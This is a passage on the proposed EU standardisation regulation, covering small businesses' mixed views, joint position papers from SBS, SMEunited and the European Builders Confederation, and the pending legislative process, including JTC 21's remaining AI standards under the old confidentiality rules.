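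Small firms have mixed views of the proposed EU standardisation regulation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists better representation of smaller companies as one of the proposal's two main aims. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. Many standards that matter to small manufacturers, such as those for the dimensions of a part, are unrelated to any law. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

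The European Parliament and the Council must still examine the proposal and can change it. The companies, national bodies and funded groups that take part in standards work will all lobby them over the wording. JTC 21 will probably finish several of its remaining AI standards under the old rules, which keep affiliations and comments confidential.
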